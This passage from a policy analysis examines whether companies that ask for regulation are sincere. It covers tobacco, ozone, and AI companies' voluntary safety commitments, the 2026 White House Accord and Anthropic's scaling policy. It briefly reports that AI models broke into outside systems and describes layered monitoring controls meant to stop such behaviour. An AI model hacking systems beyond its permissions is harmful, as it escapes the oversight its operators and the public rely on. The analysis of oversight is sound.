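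Outsiders can stay informed only if companies have to disclose what they do. According to *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (1998), a report critical of the industry, the chemical association vigorously opposed bills that would have given communities more information about toxic chemicals. King and Lenox could run their test only because an earlier law of that kind required factories to report.

### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

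Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, fought regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) until 1997 and then sought it on its own terms, according to SourceWatch's *Regulatory Strategy Project*. Lawsuits later forced the company to release its internal documents, so its reasons are unusually well known. *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* traces the reversal to a bad public image that was hurting the company's share price, political influence and staff morale. Regulation could make Philip Morris look responsible and might help it in court. Landman, writing for the campaign group PR Watch, describes a 1998 paper in which a company lawyer recommended supporting regulation as a way to maintain the status quo.

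An internal memo quoted in SourceWatch's *Campaign to Achieve FDA Regulation of Tobacco* predicted that other tobacco companies would oppose the FDA, which would give Philip Morris "a chance to distinguish itself from its competitors as a good corporate citizen". Philip Morris's staff understood Spence's point that a signal works when others won't copy it. But they wanted to signal good citizenship, and their rivals' reluctance may only have shown that those companies had more to lose from regulation.

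Givel (2005) describes how Philip Morris and major health groups backed the same House and Senate bills in 2004. These bills would have given the FDA less power over cigarettes than it has over medicines, although *Permissive nicotine regulation as a complement to traditional tobacco control* notes that ordinary citizens could easily have assumed otherwise. The bills failed, and Congress passed a later version in June 2009.

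Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, criticized that law but acknowledged its strengths. The FDA could restrict advertising, demand cuts in nicotine and other harmful ingredients, and decide whether new products could go on sale, and tobacco companies would pay fees to fund this. But the FDA couldn't ban cigarettes or reduce nicotine to zero. Products on the market by February 2007 didn't need advance approval, and the ban on flavorings exempted menthol. Glantz and colleagues argued that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo and the company led the market. Philip Morris could also hope to benefit from the FDA's good reputation. UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005) reported that in the company's own market research, 63 percent of the public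 felt FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe.

The head of Philip Morris's parent company endorsed the bill, with reservations about its limits on what manufacturers could tell customers. When R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard and other tobacco companies sued that August to overturn its marketing restrictions, Philip Morris didn't join them. So its support for this law was sincere, but it didn't support regulation in general. When Massachusetts proposed that cigarette makers disclose their ingredients, Philip Morris worked through trade associations and other businesses to oppose the rules. *Hiding in the Shadows* says this strategy creates the appearance of broad local opposition.

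### ExxonMobil's carbon tax and Facebook's internet rules

ExxonMobil endorsed a carbon tax in January 2009. Its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, argued that a tax would be simpler and more transparent than the cap-and-trade system Congress was considering, in which companies would buy and sell a limited number of emission permits. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill that June over the company's opposition. ExxonMobil later joined the Climate Leadership Council, which proposed a tax starting at $40 a ton, and pledged $1 million to a campaign for it. The tax would have cost ExxonMobil money, but it would have hurt coal more than the natural gas ExxonMobil sells. The council's original plan, which Congress never came close to passing, would also have replaced many climate regulations and protected companies from lawsuits over past emissions.

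In 2021 Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's investigative unit, secretly recorded Keith McCoy, an ExxonMobil lobbyist who thought he was talking to a recruiter. McCoy said a carbon tax wasn't going to happen and that supporting one gave the company "a talking point". He also described efforts to strip climate measures from an infrastructure bill. Darren Woods, the chief executive, apologized, said the remarks did not represent the company's position and repeated its support for carbon pricing. The Climate Leadership Council suspended ExxonMobil that August.

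McCoy may have been exaggerating to impress a recruiter, and ExxonMobil may sincerely have preferred a tax to a patchwork of regulations. But if he was right that no tax would pass, the company risked very little by supporting one, as with any pledge that depends on an unlikely condition. It could also have preferred a tax to other climate policies and still wanted no policy at all.

In March 2019, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook (now Meta), wrote in *The Washington Post* that the internet needed new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and data portability, which lets people move their data between services. The Federal Trade Commission was then investigating Facebook because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of its users. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the case that July. New rules could have raised its costs further, but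 it could afford moderators and lawyers more easily than a small competitor.

Facebook's record on actual bills was mixed. It had already endorsed the Honest Ads Act, which would have made platforms disclose who paid for political ads, and had opened a public archive of these ads without waiting for Congress. The Kids Online Safety Act would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to children. Snap and X endorsed it, but Meta didn't, and NetChoice, a trade group to which Meta belongs, opposed it. Meta instead asked Congress for a law requiring app stores to get parents' approval before young teenagers downloaded apps, which would put much of the burden on Apple and Google. Because Zuckerberg had asked for rules on broad subjects, Meta could object to almost any particular bill without contradicting him.

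### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In a 1975 newspaper advertisement, it said it was prepared to stop making any CFC shown by reputable evidence to endanger health by depleting the ozone layer. The pledge left DuPont to judge whether the evidence met that condition. When three US senators asked it to honor the pledge in early 1988, its chief executive, Richard Heckert, replied on March 4 that the evidence didn't yet justify doing so. That month, an international scientific panel reported that the ozone layer had thinned over the Northern Hemisphere, and DuPont then announced that it would phase out CFCs.

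According to Denicolò, who draws on Lyon and Maxwell, DuPont had already broken with an alliance of CFC producers in the mid-1980s and begun to lobby for tighter regulation. DuPont's promise went well beyond the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which originally required developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont later planned to stop production for the US market a year before the legal deadline, but the EPA asked it to continue so that owners of older cars could still recharge their air conditioners.

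DuPont's conduct has a good commercial explanation. The company held patents on CFC substitutes, and Denicolò notes that it gained substantial market power when the regulation came. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would switch while CFCs were still legal. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and expanded it when regulation seemed possible again.

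The profit motive makes DuPont's support for the treaty more credible. Research on substitutes was a reducible cost, in Quek's terms, because DuPont could recover the money if governments restricted CFCs. The research also gave the company a reason to want strict enforcement, since illegal CFC sales would take customers from its new products.

### Telling the requests apart

Arco asked for a standard based on a particular fuel, and Philip Morris backed a numbered bill, so anyone could see whether they stuck to their requests. ExxonMobil and Facebook mostly endorsed general ideas. Support for specific text is therefore a good sign that a company wants the rule, but a company that helps write the text can also write in exceptions.

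Support for enforcement is harder to fake if the enforcer can measure results. The chemical companies accepted detailed codes that no outsider checked, and even the later audits had no measurable effect on pollution. If a company supports a rule but opposes disclosing whether it complies, a regulator should give its support little weight.

The costs to a company that asks for regulation count for more if it has already paid them, as DuPont and Arco had. The regulator needs to compare future costs with what the company would face without the regulation it requested. For Philip Morris, FDA fees look like a sacrifice if the alternative was no regulation, but a bargain if it was more lawsuits and a tougher law a few years later.

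None of these features reveals a company's motives. DuPont and Philip Morris both followed through and expected to benefit. But the Montreal Protocol got rid of DuPont's harmful product, while the tobacco law explicitly kept Philip Morris's legal. Whether a company will support a rule and whether the rule will do enough are therefore separate questions, and an AI company that endorses a bill should be asked both.

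These cases can't establish how often companies that ask for regulation are sincere. People remember ExxonMobil because someone recorded its lobbyist, Philip Morris because courts opened its files, and DuPont because the treaty succeeded. Denicolò adds that companies advertise their overcompliance, which makes flattering anecdotes easy to find. If 900 of 1,000 requests were sincere, and 1 percent of the sincere ones and 20 percent of the insincere ones became famous, there would be 9 famous sincere requests and 20 famous insincere ones. Someone who studied only the famous cases would conclude that 69 percent of requests were insincere, when only 10 percent were.

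To estimate the real rate, a researcher would have to list every public request for regulation in an industry over some period, before looking at the outcomes, and then check what each company did when a bill arrived. King and Lenox came closest, because their data covered more than 95 percent of the chemical industry's production by volume, not just the companies that had made the news. But they measured whether a voluntary program reduced pollution, and a company that fails to clean up under a voluntary code can still sincerely want a law that would make every company do it.

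## Whether AI companies kept their voluntary commitments

Researchers who audit AI companies' promises can avoid part of the problem with famous cases, because each promise came with a public list of signatories. The US government collected promises in 2023 and 2026, and an international summit in Seoul produced another set in 2024. Audits of the 2023 and 2024 promises found mixed results and show that outsiders often can't tell whether a company kept its promises.

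### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, which is known as red-teaming
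- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognize AI-generated audio and images
- publish their models' capabilities, limitations and test results
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- support work on major problems such as climate change and cancer.

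Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that kept the original wording. Two people separately answered each question for each of the 16 companies, 480 judgments in all, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The whole team settled disagreements. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised.

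The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 develop few models of their own, so the commitment was never a good fit for them. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34 percent, and eight companies scored zero. Companies did best on labeling AI-generated content, averaging 92 percent, but many earned those points because they didn't make audio or image models. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 percent.

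### What the scores can and can't show

A company that kept a commitment without publishing evidence scored zero, even though only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. If 80 of 100 companies protected their model weights well but only half of those 80 published evidence of it, 60 companies would score zero, even though 40 of them had kept the commitment.

A score of zero for rewarding people who report flaws is stronger evidence of a broken promise than a zero for weight security. A company has good reason not to describe its defenses to people who might steal its model weights, although Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published something about theirs. A reward for reporting flaws works only if people know about it, so a company has no such reason to keep it secret.

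High scores are also hard to interpret. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies that joined Responsible Care with others that didn't, but Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, so their audit can't show whether signing changed anything. For example, all 16 companies published their models' capabilities, but they would probably have done so anyway to attract customers. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect the early signers scored higher because their business practices fit the commitments better.

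The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. Members may take safety more seriously, but they also include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which can afford plenty of staff to write safety documents. Publishing many policies, like pausing for a long time, may therefore partly be a sign of wealth.

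Of the 16 companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for sharing information with the government. Both had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly, which is much closer to admitting inspectors than to publishing a policy. The other 14 showed no sign of having done anything similar.

### The Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025 (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Anyone could check whether they kept this promise. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later.

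Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, before companies were asked to at the Seoul summit. Google DeepMind published one in the month of the summit, and the start-up Magic followed in July 2024. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) found only these four that September. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the evaluation group METR, also includes Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and NAVER, which published theirs by the deadline, some in the final week. xAI had only a draft by then and released its framework in August 2025.

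Eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework in November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They included all three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The French company Mistral also had none, and neither Mistral nor Z.ai had published one by June 2026. Some of the eight may have had no frontier model to write about. Even so, 40 percent of the signatories missed a deadline by at least nine months, though meeting it only required publishing a document.

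The signatories also made a much more demanding promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its model has reached them, and it can change its approach as the science develops if it explains why. Outsiders can therefore hardly ever tell when a company should have stopped training a model, a step that could cost it billions. They can easily tell when a company hasn't published a framework, but writing one costs little.

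The companies' safety frameworks do little to fix this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria covering how companies identify, analyze, treat and govern risks. Scores were low, which Stelling and colleagues thought might be natural in such a young field. The more serious problem is that the commitments were often too vague for a listener to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

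### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies' safety practices about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, uses evidence collected up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and whistleblower protection. Five of the nine companies also answered a survey. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

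| Company | July 2026 grade | Points | December 2025 grade | Seoul promise to publish a framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Published |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Published |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | Published |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | Signed, not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | Never signed |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | Published |
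| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | Never signed |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | Signed, not published |

The five companies that signed in Seoul and published a framework average 1.8 points, although one of them, xAI, got an F. The two that signed but published nothing average 0.6, and the two that never signed average 0.7. In this small group, signing alone did not indicate better safety practices. Publishing is linked to higher scores partly because the quality of a company's framework is one of the six areas graded.

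The experts were harshest about existential safety, meaning companies' plans to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe for humanity. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade in that area, a D+.

These grades measure whether companies meet the experts' standards, so a company could keep every promise and still get a D. The institute also isn't a neutral judge. One indicator is whether a company's leaders and staff endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the Index describes as the institute's own statement. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These are only two of 37 indicators, but they put a company that disagrees with the institute about policy at a disadvantage.

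The report accompanying the grades, which offers more direct evidence about promises, found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. All four had kept their promise to publish a framework, so a company can keep its promise to have a safety policy while removing the most demanding promise in it.

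The Future of Life Institute says it publishes the Index to offset competitive pressure with reputational pressure. In the theory's terms, it is trying to raise audience costs. Of the eight companies it had graded in December, one improved by July, three stayed the same and four got worse. The institute had added indicators for safety incidents and military use in the meantime, so a harder test may explain some of the decline. Still, if bad grades did companies much harm, more of them should have improved.

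### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, after several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, President Trump and six executives signed a new voluntary agreement. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

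Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the Accord asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
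2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Company representatives will also meet regularly to agree on standards. The Accord creates no legal requirements, though it mentions that turning these steps into laws over time may make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". He also planned to appoint someone to oversee the agreement, along with a committee of about ten people to watch over the whole effort, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

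The audit is the most promising of the four layers because it comes closest to admitting inspectors. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, so a company could complete all four without the public or the government learning what the auditor found. Under the Accord, each company also chooses its own auditor, and Responsible Care's outside certification had no visible effect on pollution.

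Compliance will be hard to judge because the six companies had already adopted several of the Accord's practices before signing it, according to Deutscher (2026). That article, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, also notes that leading laboratories' controls sometimes failed. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, so nobody can credit the Accord with that decision. Finding these practices at a company today is therefore weak evidence that it is keeping its commitments. An auditor or board committee appointed since September 29 would be better evidence, and a release delayed because of an auditor's findings would be better still.

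### Why vague promises cost so little

Outsiders can punish a company for breaking a promise only if they learn what it did and agree that this broke the promise. In the earlier example, a 50 percent chance of detection made the expected penalty 15, enough to deter an insincere company that would gain 10 by signing. If the promise is worded so loosely that outsiders who know what the company did would call it a breach only a quarter of the time, the expected penalty falls to 3.75. That is less than the gain, so the insincere company signs.

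The White House audit suggests how loosely real commitments can be worded. The two scorers had the same questions and the same kind of evidence, but they disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgments. They agreed on the other 76 percent, but tossing coins would have produced agreement about half the time. Wang and colleagues blamed much of the disagreement on the commitments' ambiguity. If two careful researchers disagree this often, a company accused of breaking its word will usually be able to argue that it didn't.

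In one commitment, for instance, companies promised to work on "protecting children". Meta got the point for its partnerships with two child-protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The scorers gave credit for any constructive step because they found no way in the text to weigh it against the company's other actions.

The original commitments also covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, for which the text gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. A company that stayed slightly behind its rivals could have argued that it had promised nothing about its own models. The September 2023 version closed this loophole by comparing each new model with the same company's best existing one.

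A company can have honest reasons to keep a promise general. A detailed rule about testing could be out of date within a year, and Shrikanth Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the Accord balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. But a sincere company can add the details itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did to meet each commitment. A signatory of the Accord could similarly name its auditor, set a date for the first audit and promise to publish the findings. This would add very little burden for a company already following the Accord, but would be risky for one that wasn't.

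### Whether the promises led to something firmer

Even commitments that reveal little about the companies making them could be useful if they shaped later laws and practices. There is some good evidence that they did. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI built on the commitments companies had made that July. The government later rescinded the order, so the voluntary commitments outlasted the binding policy based on them.

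The Seoul commitments probably had a more lasting effect. The number of companies with a safety framework rose from four in September 2024 to twelve by late 2025, and several of the new frameworks appeared just before the deadline, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Stelling and colleagues add that new legislation increasingly includes these frameworks in its reporting requirements, which gives legal force to documents that began as voluntary.

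The idea also seems to have spread to companies that never signed in Seoul. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed domestic commitments that closely resembled the Seoul ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). They promised to test their models for severe threats and be open about what the models could do. But DeepSeek still had no published safety framework in mid-2026.

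The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect companies preparing for a law rather than keeping a voluntary promise.

Voluntary promises can also prevent a law, as in Maxwell and colleagues' model. On the day he signed the Accord, Trump said the government wouldn't support calls for "guardrails" or other restrictions on AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the Accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the recent safety failures. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. If Amodei is right, the document's most important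 sentence is the one about future laws. But if the Accord satisfies Congress, it will have protected the companies from stricter rules.

Even if listeners learn nothing from a promise when a company signs it, the promise may become informative later. Once a legislature proposes to require outside audits, a company that signed the Accord can't easily call them unworkable, and will look inconsistent if it opposes them altogether. It can still object to the penalties, the deadlines or the choice of auditor. The Accord doesn't mention penalties, so objecting to them wouldn't contradict anything the company signed.

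## What scaling policies say about competitors

In Seoul, AI companies promised not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds, with no exception for what rivals were doing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written such an exception, or competitor clause, into their scaling policies, the published frameworks that set out which safeguards their models need as they become more capable. A competitor clause puts the admission of competitive pressure in writing and attaches conditions to it, so a listener can ask what would trigger the clause and what the company would then have to do.

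### From an emergency exception to a new default

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. It matched levels of danger with sets of safeguards, and the company committed to pause if a model reached a new level before the safeguards were ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, quotes a passage showing that this version already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". An ordinary competitor with a careless product wouldn't have qualified. The example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a situation where AI would help with the defense.

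In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception to apply if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

Readers could easily miss this exception because it was in a footnote and the main text sounded much firmer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still opened by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

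Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, without that language. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from its recommendations for the whole industry, of which it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The recommendations include security strong enough to prevent state-backed theft of model weights. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, such as filters against requests for help with biological weapons, so the change weakened only its promises about future models.

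The old policy also had an exception, but Williams and Freund point out that the default changed. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts from looser safeguards and will raise them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

The default matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance of finding out how good their safeguards are. In the other 80 percent of cases, the old policy keeps the strict standard in force because Anthropic can't show that it needs the exception, while the new policy doesn't apply the standard because Anthropic can't show that its rivals have met it. Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information.

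### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Appendix A of version 3.0 contains the commitments that depend on competitors. It describes three scenarios:

| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it then promises | Must it delay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and no competitor will have one soon | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
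| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it matches them |
| General upleveling | One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | No |

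A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which is roughly the point where AI doubles the speed of AI progress.

AI leaders usually complain about a close race in which at least one rival is careless. The table doesn't include this situation. In such a race, Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all careful, so it isn't obliged to delay.

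If Anthropic is ahead, it can lose at most its lead by keeping the promise. A company four months ahead would have to wait about four months before racing again. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a company that waited lost only about 1.5 percent of its value compared with racing throughout. The loss could be much larger if being first brought lasting customers. But Anthropic would also need clear evidence about its competitors' unreleased models, which they have strong reasons to hide.

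The scenario in which competitors have strong safety measures is even less likely. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors, each is 70 percent likely to be careful, and a careful one has a 50 percent chance of proving it to Anthropic. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them are careful and prove it is 0.35 to the fourth power, or about 1.5 percent. Because the condition is so unlikely to be met, Anthropic gives up very little by making the pledge.

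General upleveling needs only one careful competitor, so it will probably apply more often than the other two. Williams and Freund think it could help start a "race to the top". But it leaves out any safeguard that would burden Anthropic more than the competitor, and the policy explicitly doesn't require a delay.

### Who decides

Anthropic decides whether a scenario applies. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, makes judgment calls about interpretation. That officer and the chief executive also make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or release as a result.

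Anthropic's scaling policy requires extra approval when a major part of the case for going ahead with a model is that other companies' systems pose much of the risk anyway. The policy calls this argument a marginal risk analysis. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must then both approve the risk report, which must also describe what Anthropic did to encourage regulation.

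The strength of this check depends on how independent those people are. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's IPO filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Outsiders can criticize the decision but can't reverse it. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers see almost everything, must not have a financial interest in the company, and can publish their disagreements as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

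### The later versions and the November threshold

Version 3.4, from July 8, 2026, the latest in the policy's changelog, keeps the same three scenarios, but some of the changes since February affect how they work.

In April, Anthropic added that Appendix A doesn't stop it from pausing in other circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix doesn't require it. As Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page, it had always been free to pause, so the sentence describes its attitude and adds no obligation. Later that month, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers, which does limit management a little.

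Anthropic also revised its definition of the automated research threshold in April and again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold isn't crossed if help from AI only keeps AI progress at its old pace, even if progress would have slowed to half that pace without it. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it has found difficult to define. But both scenarios that require delay depend on this definition, so the company can alter when its promises apply without changing Appendix A.

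Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on November 10 Anthropic told prospective investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

Under Appendix A, this announcement didn't by itself oblige Anthropic to delay anything. A delay would have been required only if Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor was close, or strong evidence that all the relevant competitors were safe. Its existing plan for the threshold was to log all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically and report the results. The delay to its next model that Amodei (2026) announced later that month in *We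 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* was voluntary.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same case to TIME, saying that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing quickly.

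This argument supports an exception better than it supports changing the default. The 2024 footnote already covered a race against careless rivals, and Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". So the case for a rewrite has to rest on Anthropic's other reasons.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced it. First, its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong claim that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous either. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were out before it finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organization RAND had judged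 that its highest standard for protecting model weights, aimed at the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help.

Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause in its policy by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It said this would have undermined the policy's intent. Its decision not to do so counts in its favor, because a company that cared only about appearances would probably have chosen the looser definition. Few people would have noticed, since the safeguards didn't exist yet.

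Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued that if crossing a threshold triggers a pause, the company has a strong incentive not to declare that it has crossed one. Suppose a company would lose 100 from a pause, and expects to lose 20 in reputation if outsiders later discover that it kept quiet. It will keep quiet, so the stricter rule produces neither the pause nor the warning. If it would lose only 5 from declaring the threshold crossed, in extra reports and security work, it will declare.

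Anthropic's conduct in November is consistent with this. It declared that it had met the threshold before any of its released models had clearly done so. But the declaration appeared in a document for investors, where omitting something important can have legal consequences, so the new policy may not be the reason for it. And the old policy didn't always lead to silence. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for a model without being sure the model needed them, although those safeguards were much less of a burden than a pause.

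Another way to remove the incentive to keep quiet is to keep the pause but have an outside body decide whether the threshold has been crossed. The incentive exists because the company that would have to pause makes that decision itself. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) showed that outsiders can do much of the work. With access to private data, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15. An outside judge would remove the conflict of interest, but the answer could still be ambiguous, as it was in this very close case. According to Zinner, the private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, when the threshold is 2, and most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models hadn't crossed it.

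### What a pause would have told everyone else

Williams and Freund ended up fairly positive about version 3.0 because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They worry mainly that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also point to the loss of a signal. If Anthropic had paused, governments and rivals would have had good reason to believe that it considered the danger serious, and the shock might have helped solve the collective action problem. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptably high and then explains why it is releasing the model anyway won't have the same effect.

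A long pause is a strong signal because a sincere company loses less from it than an insincere one. Anthropic argues that a lone pause achieves nothing, but it considers only the direct effect on the race, not what others would learn from seeing a leading company give up revenue or whether they would act differently as a result. That effect could be small, and a government worried about China might conclude that the other companies should speed up.

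A frank risk report can also hurt the company that publishes it. In its policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. Investors, insurers and regulators would read such an admission closely. It would be more informative than a general remark about the race because it would concern a named model that the company was selling.

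Williams and Freund also think Anthropic's own logic required it to push harder for strong rules than it was, although they recognized that the political climate made this difficult. If only regulation can solve the problem, and Karnofsky is right that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely", then a company that has just given up its unilateral promise should do more to bring that regulation about. Karnofsky worried that overreaching politically could backfire. Such caution may be good tactics, but an insincere company would give the same reason for asking for little.

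Since then, Anthropic has moved in the direction they recommended. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic plans to publish policy proposals on the speed of AI research, not just the release of dangerous models. If Anthropic keeps to that date, the proposals will appear about two months after it announced that it had met the threshold.

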